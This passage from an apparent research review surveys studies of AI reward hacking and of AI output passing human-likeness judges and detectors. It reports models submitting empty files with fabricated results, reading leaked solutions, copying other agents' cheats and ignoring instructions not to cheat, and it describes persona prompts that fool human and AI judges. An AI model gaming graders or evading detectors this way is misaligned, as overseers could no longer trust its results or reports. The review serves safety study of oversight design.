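Some gaming depends on details of the grader that no habit could supply. Thaman describes a task in which DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to prepare data, train a small machine-learning model and report that model's performance. R1-Zero read the code that would check its submission and noticed that the code never opened the trained model, so it submitted an empty file and made-up results. In its written reasoning, it presented this as a way to produce a valid submission in the time available. Earlier training may have given R1-Zero the habit of reading the checking code, but it had to find this flaw itself.

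Models can find such flaws even without seeing the grader's code. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers hid the checking code and told three leading models to pass 1,860 computer tasks without solving them. The models succeeded on 409 tasks, or 22%. This measures only their ability to game the checks, since the researchers told them to do it.

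METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do by themselves, found that OpenAI's o3 gamed some of its tasks without being asked to. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that o3 did this in 0.7% of its attempts at one collection of tasks, but more than 43 times as often on another, where it could see the entire scoring function. It gamed one task in the second collection on every attempt. The higher rate is what one would expect if the model plans using the information it has, though METR notes that the tasks in the second collection may also have been harder.

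METR leans towards the view that o3 cheats out of habit. METR's scores never affected o3's rewards, so it infers that o3 learned to cheat in training and kept doing so in similar settings. This alone is weak evidence, because a model told to get a high score might decide to cheat without any such habit. Another task gives stronger evidence. On it, o3 often wrote code to read the answers to a set of programming questions, when there were no answers to read. A model planning from the facts in front of it would have had no reason to do this. The behaviour makes more sense if answers had often been available to o3 in training.

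*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI* (Vaid, 2026) gives clearer evidence that what a model knows about the grader affects how often it cheats. Vaid used programming problems from *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025). One of the tests for each problem expects a wrong answer, so only a program that cheats can pass. The instructions forbade cheating and told the model to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task. GPT-5.6 Luna cheated in 4 of 68 attempts with these instructions alone, and in 30 of 68 when Vaid added a sentence saying that programs passing the visible tests would be accepted. The model was the same in both groups and had no examples to copy, so only the added sentence can explain the difference. It may have made cheating look worthwhile, or it may have sounded like permission.

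The reason reinforcement learning makes models game new graders more is less clear. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight situations in which a model could score well by doing something its users didn't want. In one, it could reach a sales quota by recording invalid sales. In another, a customer-service model could give the link for rating it to friendly customers but not to angry ones. The researchers tested four models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, and gaming increased in all four, by between 32% and 170% of the earlier rate.

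On average, the rate quadrupled in the three coding situations but rose by only 43% in the other five. These models had trained on many coding problems, so the pattern is consistent with a habit that is strongest when a new grader resembles those from training. But models also learn to reason more thoroughly during this training, and some of the earlier models were too weak to complete the more complicated tasks, whether honestly or by cheating. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner say they can't separate the effect of learned exploits from that of a general style of reasoning.

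The researchers also varied how long the models reasoned. All six models gamed more overall at the high reasoning setting than at the low one, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error, and every model gamed less at the high setting in at least one situation. Two Claude models gamed at least as much with no reasoning at all, so some gaming seems to be automatic rather than planned.

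### Copying examples

Models that rarely cheat on their own may do so after seeing another model cheat. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained a small model until it often cheated on programming tests by adding a file that made failed tests count as passed. They then asked models from several companies to solve problems after showing them ten of the small model's submissions for other problems. Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 85% of its own submissions and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 77%, but GPT-5.5 in fewer than 1%. Almost none of these models cheated when the examples came from versions of the small model that had missed part of the training, so the original examples must have caused the cheating.

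The models may not always have copied the first cheat deliberately. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues point out that the file it used looks like an ordinary testing file, so a model might include it without recognizing it as cheating. A different cheat, which ended the test program early and reported success, spread much less, and Claude Opus 4.7 used it in only 19% of submissions.

Vaid found an even stronger effect with GPT-5.6 Luna. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Marking the cheat as rejected reduced copying, but most agents still copied it.

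Vaid also tested whether the cheating would carry over to a new problem when the agent could no longer see the example. If the new problem came later in the same conversation, 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again. Among agents that had seen no cheat, the figure was 32%. But when a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Most of the carry-over disappeared without the conversation, so the agents had not acquired a lasting habit. The new problem also had the same kind of flawed test, so the change was smaller than the one from arithmetic puzzles to HumanEval.

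The 2024 experiments with GPT-3.5 Turbo suggest that gaming learned in training carries over more widely than gaming prompted by examples in context. Training on examples of gaming raised the rate of gaming on quite different questions, whereas placing 20 such examples in the context mainly affected questions similar to the examples. The comparison slightly favours training because it used hundreds of examples.

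A system could start fooling a human-likeness filter without any change to its parameters, by imitating outputs that have already passed. When Vaid showed agents an accepted cheat as though it were their own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 repeated it. Similarly, if a system accidentally produces an output that the filter wrongly accepts, and can see that it passed, it might produce more like it. Such an accident would be less obvious to the system than Vaid's cheats were, and developers could avoid the risk by not letting the system see the filter's decisions.

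### Whether more capable models do it more

In *ImpossibleBench*, more capable models generally cheated more. GPT-5, the strongest model in the comparison, cheated on 76% of one set of realistic software tasks. But newer Claude models cheated less than the weaker Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Thaman tested 13 models on tasks they could complete honestly and found rates of gaming from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for R1-Zero, a much weaker model. DeepSeek-V3, which began from the same base model as R1-Zero but learned mainly from examples instead of rewards, gamed only 0.6% of the time. Differences in training seem to affect how often models cheat more than differences in ability do.

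A model's ranking and how often it cheats also change from one grader to another. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) gave models 89 computer tasks and a folder of solutions and tests that seemed to have been left there by mistake. Among four leading models, GLM-5.2 opened these files most often. On *ImpossibleBench*, the same four cheated on 78% to 100% of the problems they tried, and GLM-5.2 cheated least. On another collection, EvilGenie, none of them cheated on more than 2% of the problems.

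Task difficulty is a better guide to when models game their graders. Roth and colleagues found more gaming on harder tasks, and Thaman found that models with rates near zero gamed more when the tasks became harder. Greater ability should therefore reduce gaming on ordinary tasks, because the model can do them. A human-likeness filter might undo this advantage on problems beyond any human. No human-like output can solve such a problem, so a system that tries both to solve it and to pass the filter is in much the same position as a model facing an impossible test, and can either fail honestly or exploit a flaw in the filter.

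### What instructions and training can change

Telling a model not to cheat sometimes works very well and sometimes hardly at all. The table gives results from Zhong and colleagues, whose tests contradicted each other, and from Roth and colleagues, who left solutions where the model could access them. The starting rates come from runs with a loosely worded instruction in the first two rows and with no added instruction in the rest.

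| Model | Unfamiliar grader | Rate at start | Instruction | Rate with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Contradictory tests | 92% | Stop and explain if a test is wrong | 1% |
| o3 | Contradictory tests | Over 85% | Stop and explain if a test is wrong | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Solutions within reach | 34.5% | Avoid unintended ways of solving the task | 15.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Solutions within reach | 34.5% | Don't open solution or test files | 0% |
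| GLM-5.2 | Solutions within reach | 44.9% | Avoid unintended ways of solving the task | 25.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Solutions within reach | 47.7% | Avoid unintended ways of solving the task | 59.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Solutions within reach | 47.7% | Don't read the folder | 16.3% |

The general warning is the most relevant to a filter, because developers can't forbid a flaw they don't know about. It roughly halved the rate for two models and appears to have made the third worse. When METR told o3 not to cheat on one task, or told it to solve the task as intended, the instruction made almost no difference, and o3 still planned to cheat in most attempts. Yet when METR asked o3 whether one such plan followed the user's intentions, it answered no ten times out of ten.

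Giving a model an honest alternative to cheating often reduces cheating. When Zhong and colleagues let models flag a faulty task for a human, GPT-5's cheating on one set of software tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases and never cheated, even when it could see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. A human-likeness filter could similarly let the system report that it has no human-like solution.

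Developers can also make the grader harder to exploit. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to almost zero in *ImpossibleBench*, although the models also did worse on the ordinary versions of the tasks. Simple precautions, such as removing files that gave away answers, cut gaming by 88% in Thaman's tasks without making the models less successful. These measures work against planning by withholding information the model would need to plan an exploit.

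Changes in training can reduce gaming directly. Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheating solutions, 1.2% of the total, from the set their model learned from. Cheating then stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles, more than under any other method they tried. Reducing the reward for cheating also worked, but it requires detecting the cheating, which is much harder when outputs are beyond human ability. Penalties may also teach a model to hide its gaming instead of stopping.

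### From test suites to a learned critic

Most of the graders in these experiments were programs with flaws that the researchers knew about and had often planted. A model could exploit them by editing a file, copying an answer or writing a special case for one test. A human-likeness critic has no file to edit, so a system would have to fool it by finding text that a neural network misjudges, which is a different skill from spotting a careless line of code. The experiments are therefore better evidence of whether models will be inclined to game a new critic than of whether they could.

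*Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) offers a closer comparison. Researchers trained one language model to write preambles, instructions placed before a question, so that a second model's answers would score higher with a judge called Command R+. Three other judges that played no part in the training scored these answers highest. Human evaluators found almost nothing suspicious about the answers.

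The preamble writer learned a skill that works on learned critics it hadn't seen, much as the opening phrases that fooled one judge also fooled others. It didn't need to know which judge would read the answers or reason about that judge's weaknesses. But some of the higher scores might reflect better answers instead of fooled judges. The judges were also rating quality, which language models may assess in similar ways, and a critic trained to recognise human authorship might have quite different flaws.

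Training against a learned judge doesn't expose every flaw in it, however. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), researchers taught models to occasionally produce certain patterns of wrong answer, then trained them with a language-model judge as the only source of reward. Exploitation rose sharply in only 14 of 462 combinations of training run and pattern. A model without this preparation produced such answers 5 times in 76,800 samples and never began to exploit them. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model already does occasionally, so a system may train against many critics without learning about flaws its outputs never trigger, though it could still find those flaws by reasoning.

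The other limitation is that nearly all the models had trained against some grader, so their behaviour is weak evidence about a pure imitator. Hu, Wright and colleagues came closest to testing one. They took models trained only to predict text and gave them requests that slightly encouraged gaming, such as writing a highly persuasive review of a phone with known faults. Two of the most capable models gamed 4.1% and 4.7% of these requests, but the criteria for gaming were loose enough to include some innocent answers. Fewer than 1% of the models' responses contained any reasoning about how to get a high reward.

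The researchers then trained the models further on invented documents about Claude, Anthropic's language model. Some documents described Claude as prone to gaming its rewards, but none showed how. After training on these, the two models gamed 7.2% and 9.1% of the requests, compared with 2.9% and 3.5% after training on documents that said Claude never did this. In a stricter test, a model could overwrite the code that graded its program. One of the two attempted this in 0.02% of cases without any invented documents and in 0.09% after training on those that described Claude as prone to gaming. By then, it had received rewards only for formatting its answers correctly.

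These models were modest by current standards, and the researchers called the results preliminary. Still, the rates are far below those of models that had been rewarded for solving problems, which fits the view that imitators have little tendency to game graders. The documents make this slightly less reassuring, because an imitator learns from what people write about AI, and people now write a great deal about AI systems that cheat.

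## How current models fare when judged for human-likeness

Researchers have also tested whether judges can tell current models' output from human work, without training the models against those judges. Such judging is much closer to what a human-likeness filter does than running programming tests is.

### Captions, conversations and eye movements

In *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues collected 36,499 answers from 636 people and 37 AI models across six tasks. Three involved language: captioning a picture, word association and conversation. The other three involved vision: naming a picture's main colour, naming objects in it, and looking around it while a camera tracks the eyes. The researchers then ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges. In a typical test, a judge saw one answer and said whether it came from a human or an AI.

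People did little better than guessing, with an average accuracy of 53% to 58% depending on the task. The AI judges, mostly simple classifiers trained on labelled examples, usually did better.

| Task | People, on human answers | People, on AI answers | AI judge, on human answers | AI judge, on AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions | 67% | 46% | 72% | 83% |
| Conversation | 66% | 47% | 65% | 67% |
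| Naming objects | 53% | 63% | 90% | 72% |
| Eye movements | 63% | 50% | 79% | 80% |

The AI judge also did better than people on word associations but worse on colours. In the conversation task, it saw only one sentence at a time, while people saw the whole exchange.

Many of the answers that fooled people still differed from human ones in ways a simple program could learn. The clearest case is Blenderbot, which was the hardest chatbot for people to identify but the easiest for the AI judge. In conversations between two AIs, people took Blenderbot for a human 67% of the time, while they recognised real people talking to each other as human only 64% of the time.

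The AI judges had an advantage because they had trained on other answers from the same models. Their accuracy fell when Zhang and colleagues tested them on models left out of that training. They still beat people on captions and word associations but did slightly worse than them on conversation.

### Whether more capable models imitate better

Zhang and colleagues report almost no correlation between how well a model imitates humans and how well it scores on standard measures. For example, the captioning model GIT scored higher than another model, BLIP, but BLIP imitated humans better. This suggests that a system could get much better at a task without getting any better at passing for human, so capability alone may not defeat a filter.

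The comparison is weaker evidence than it sounds because it covers only captions, and the standard metrics, BLEU and CIDEr, mainly measure how closely a caption's wording matches captions that people wrote, not general capability. GPT-4o, which the researchers chose as the best general-purpose model available, kept judges' accuracy close to 50% on all six tasks with no special training for any of them.

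In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) had nine open models write replies to social media posts, and trained a classifier to tell these from real replies. The classifier was right at least 85% of the time at first, and 70% to 80% of the time after the researchers tried various ways of making the replies more realistic. Here too, size didn't help, and a version of Llama with 70 billion parameters was no more human-like than much smaller models. Training mattered more, as models that had only learned to predict text were harder to detect than versions further trained to follow instructions. That fits Cohen and Hutter's view that a pure imitator's output should look human without any effort to fool anyone.

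The best evidence on the other side comes from models imitating other models. In *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (2026), Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues had nine models take turns trying to convince one another that they were the same model. GPT-5.4 fooled the others 91% of the time on average, while the much weaker Ministral 8B did so only 38% of the time. Scores that combined skill at fooling and judging roughly matched the usual capability rankings.

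The two studies may not conflict. Capability could matter a lot in the imitation game, where the task was to pass as human and a capable model could work out how. It could matter very little in the captioning study, where the models were just writing captions.

The imitation game also complicates the idea of keeping a critic as capable as the system it judges. GPT-5.4 was the best at fooling others, but as a judge it was right only 55% of the time, compared with 81% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Models of similar general ability can evidently differ widely in how well they imitate and how well they judge. Results also depended heavily on how much information each side had. Claude Opus 4.6 caught Gemini imitating it 40% of the time after one exchange and 90% of the time after three or more. But when Gemini could first ask a real copy of Opus one question, it fooled Opus every time in a small set of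 trials.

### Passing in live conversation

Alan Turing's original 1950 test lets the judge ask questions. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, had each judge exchange messages with a human witness and an AI simultaneously on a split screen for up to five minutes. The judge then chose which was human. The judges and human witnesses were 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people recruited online, and they played 1,023 games.

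The AI's win rate is the share of games in which the judge picked the AI as the human. The researchers gave two models a "persona" prompt, which told them to act like an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. They also tested ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, and models given a plainer prompt.

| AI | Win rate with persona | Win rate without persona |
|---|---|---|
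| GPT-4.5 | 73% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 56% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | not tested | 21% |
| ELIZA | not applicable | 23% |

In a repeat with 15-minute conversations, GPT-5 had a win rate of 59% with the persona, and Llama had 56%.

Every language model in the table was told to convince the judge it was human, even with the plainer prompt, which also included recent news and the instructions given to human players. The persona prompt added guidance on how to do this, and that roughly doubled GPT-4.5's win rate. Jones and Bergen had chosen the persona after trying five prompts on seven models, so they had already searched a little for what fools human judges. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggests that the models can appear human but may be less able to figure out how.

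A newer model seems to have written an effective role prompt for itself. For a test in Finnish in May 2026, Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, gave ChatGPT 5.2 the game description that human players received and asked it to write its own role prompt. They added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answers. Seventeen judges picked the human, 16 picked the AI and 3 were undecided, although the researchers had expected judges to do well because models learn from much less Finnish than English. The 36 games are too few to rule out that judges would be right about two-thirds of the time in a larger test. Still, the result fits Erdil's argument that a model of human behaviour also learns what people consider human.

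Many of the judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human, and when they relied on language they were wrong more often than right. They did better when they drew on what they knew about language models' abilities and limits.

None of this measures how often a system passes when it isn't trying to. Jones and Bergen expect a model with no prompt to fail for trivial reasons, such as saying it is an AI. If so, a filter would discard nearly everything, and accidental passes could make up much of what was left, as with the planner that rarely produces anything human-like. Developers would also be tempted to fix the low pass rate by telling the system to sound human, but then it would be trying to pass.

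### The same conversations, judged by machines

*Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) gave AI judges 557 pairs of transcripts from Jones and Bergen's games. People had picked the human in 55% of these pairs. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 78% of the time and GPT-5.5 76%. GPTZero, a commercial detector that relies on statistical patterns in the text, was right 89% of the time.

The persona prompt fooled some of these judges but not others. Opus 4.6 was right 96% of the time when the AI had no persona and 59% when it had one. GPT-5.5 fell from 93% to 58%, and people from 69% to 40%. GPTZero did about as well either way. Jones and Bergen chose the prompt for its effect on people, yet it worked nearly as well on two language models that played no part in the choice. This is a direct example of a trick carrying over to new judges, but a fairly mild one, because both models still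 did slightly better than chance.

GPTZero had a different weakness. It was right about ELIZA only 59% of the time, whereas Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 recognised ELIZA's clumsy replies every time. Hager and colleagues call GPTZero more of an LLM detector than an AI detector, because it has learned statistical patterns of popular language models that ELIZA doesn't share. A superintelligence built in some new way might not share them either. Using both kinds of critic together should help, since their blind spots differ. By contrast, the twelve digit classifiers that one set of altered images could fool were nearly identical. Hager and colleagues suggest testing such combinations of critics.

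Language models are sometimes worse judges than people. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), which used recorded speech, people were right 73% of the time. Nine AI judges averaged 45%, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 63%. Several of the AI judges classified most of the dialogues as human.

### Detectors and newer models

A filter's critic would have to judge systems newer than those it was trained on. Results so far are mixed and depend on how much the new system differs from the older ones.

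*Detecting the Machine* (2026) trained detectors on ChatGPT's answers to questions and tested them on five unseen open models. Given one AI answer and one human answer of the same kind, the RoBERTa-based detector would give the AI answer the more machine-like score at least 97.6% of the time. But the unseen models were small, with 1 to 13 billion parameters, so they hardly represent systems more capable than ChatGPT. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) also found that detectors trained on one GPT model can work well on related ones, but noted that older detectors often struggle with newer systems. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) tested detectors on text from models released after the training data was collected, and the share of AI texts that passed as human varied widely by model.

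Detection rates also depend on the kind of text. In *SnapJudge*, Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026) removed passages from papers written before ChatGPT existed and had 15 language models write replacements in each paper's style. The models weren't trying to evade detection. Pangram 4, a leading commercial detector, flagged only 36% of the strongest models' proofs when given the proofs' source code. It caught 87.5% after the researchers adjusted its threshold, so the original threshold had caused most of the misses. The researchers' own detector, SnapJudge, was trained on mathematical papers and uses images of the page. It caught 92% of these proofs while wrongly flagging one human passage in a thousand.

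Training a detector on the relevant kind of writing evidently helps, which supports Cannell's proposal to keep retraining the critic. A stricter threshold would help too. Detectors like SnapJudge are set to avoid accusing human authors of using AI, so they let some AI text through. A filter should let through very little that isn't human-like, even if that means discarding plenty of work that is.

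Experience with AI only sometimes helps people tell AI from humans. Zhang and colleagues found that 33 AI experts were better than other people at recognising AI answers, but not human ones. In Jones and Bergen's games, neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots made a consistent difference.

People also use tools that disguise AI text. Developers can tune such a tool against the detectors it is meant to beat, so its success is weak evidence about systems that never trained against a critic.

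### Human-like or merely convincing

Language models are first trained to predict human text, so when one passes for human, its output may really be like a human's. In that case the judge hasn't made a mistake that matters. The model may instead have exploited a flaw in the judge, and a pass rate alone doesn't distinguish between these two cases.

An AI that behaved exactly like the people it competed with would win half its games. GPT-4.5 won 73%, so it must have differed from them in ways that judges liked. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how well someone fits the judge's idea of a human, which some real people fit better than others. They add that human players might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they had also pretended to be introverted 19-year-olds.

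A better method is to check whether another judge can find differences that the first one missed. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) had people and GPT models answer questions about short stories involving lies, irony and misunderstandings. Judges saw a human answer and an AI answer to the same story. The researchers measured accuracy by d′, which is 0 for guessing and rises as a judge gets better at telling the two apart. They also trained a simple classifier on 12 text features, such as length, typing errors and punctuation, to see how much evidence of their source the answers contained.

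| | GPT-4's answers | GPT-5's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the simple classifier | 98.3% | 92.5% |
| People choosing the AI answer (d′) | 1.36 | 0.77 |
| People choosing the human answer (d′) | 1.10 | 0.27 |
| The same GPT model choosing the AI answer (d′) | 0.79 | 2.09 |
| The same GPT model choosing the human answer (d′) | −1.11 | 2.01 |

GPT-5's answers were somewhat more human-like than GPT-4's, but they still contained plenty of evidence that people failed to use and GPT-5 used well. GPT-4 did worse than chance when asked to find the human answer, because it associated longer answers with humans. When asked to find the AI's answer, it correctly associated longer answers with AI. From one generation to the next, the model improved more as a judge than as an imitator, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to keep the critic level with the system.

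This method can show that a judge has missed something, but it can't show that nothing is left to find. A stronger judge might succeed where every available one fails, and no experiment can try every detector that the strong Turing test allows. The classifier and the judges may also all miss the same thing. Pagan and colleagues found that some of the models that best evaded their main classifier, such as the smaller Llama, differed the most from people in the topics and emotions they wrote about. When the researchers generated 20 replies and kept the one a classifier rated most human, the chosen replies were less similar in meaning to what the real person had written.

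Another problem with using these results to predict how a filter would perform is that detectors look for signs of who wrote something, while a filter is supposed to judge whether a human could have come up with it. Huang and colleagues investigated why AI-written mathematics is detectable. They found that formatting gave much of it away, and they rejected the explanations that its content is different in kind or contains more mistakes. A critic that had learned to judge by formatting would discard an ordinary proof with the wrong formatting, and might pass a superhuman one with the right formatting. The tasks in these studies were also all within human ability, so the studies didn't test whether a model could get something truly inhuman past a judge.

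To test whether outputs are human-like or only fool the critic, researchers would need outputs that are inhuman in some way they can measure without the critic. In chess, for example, they could train a critic to tell human games from computer games, then have a program far stronger than any person try to win while passing as human. The game results would show the program's strength. If it reliably beat the best human players and its games still passed, the critic would have missed what was inhuman about them. The critic would have to judge long runs of games, because a person might have played any one of them.

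The researchers could run the same program without mentioning the critic and compare how often it passed. A higher pass rate when the critic was mentioned would show that the program was adapting its play to pass. Varying what it could learn about the critic would show how much information it needed to do this. A second program, trained only to predict human moves, would show how often the critic passes play that really is human-like. None of the studies described here combines these comparisons.
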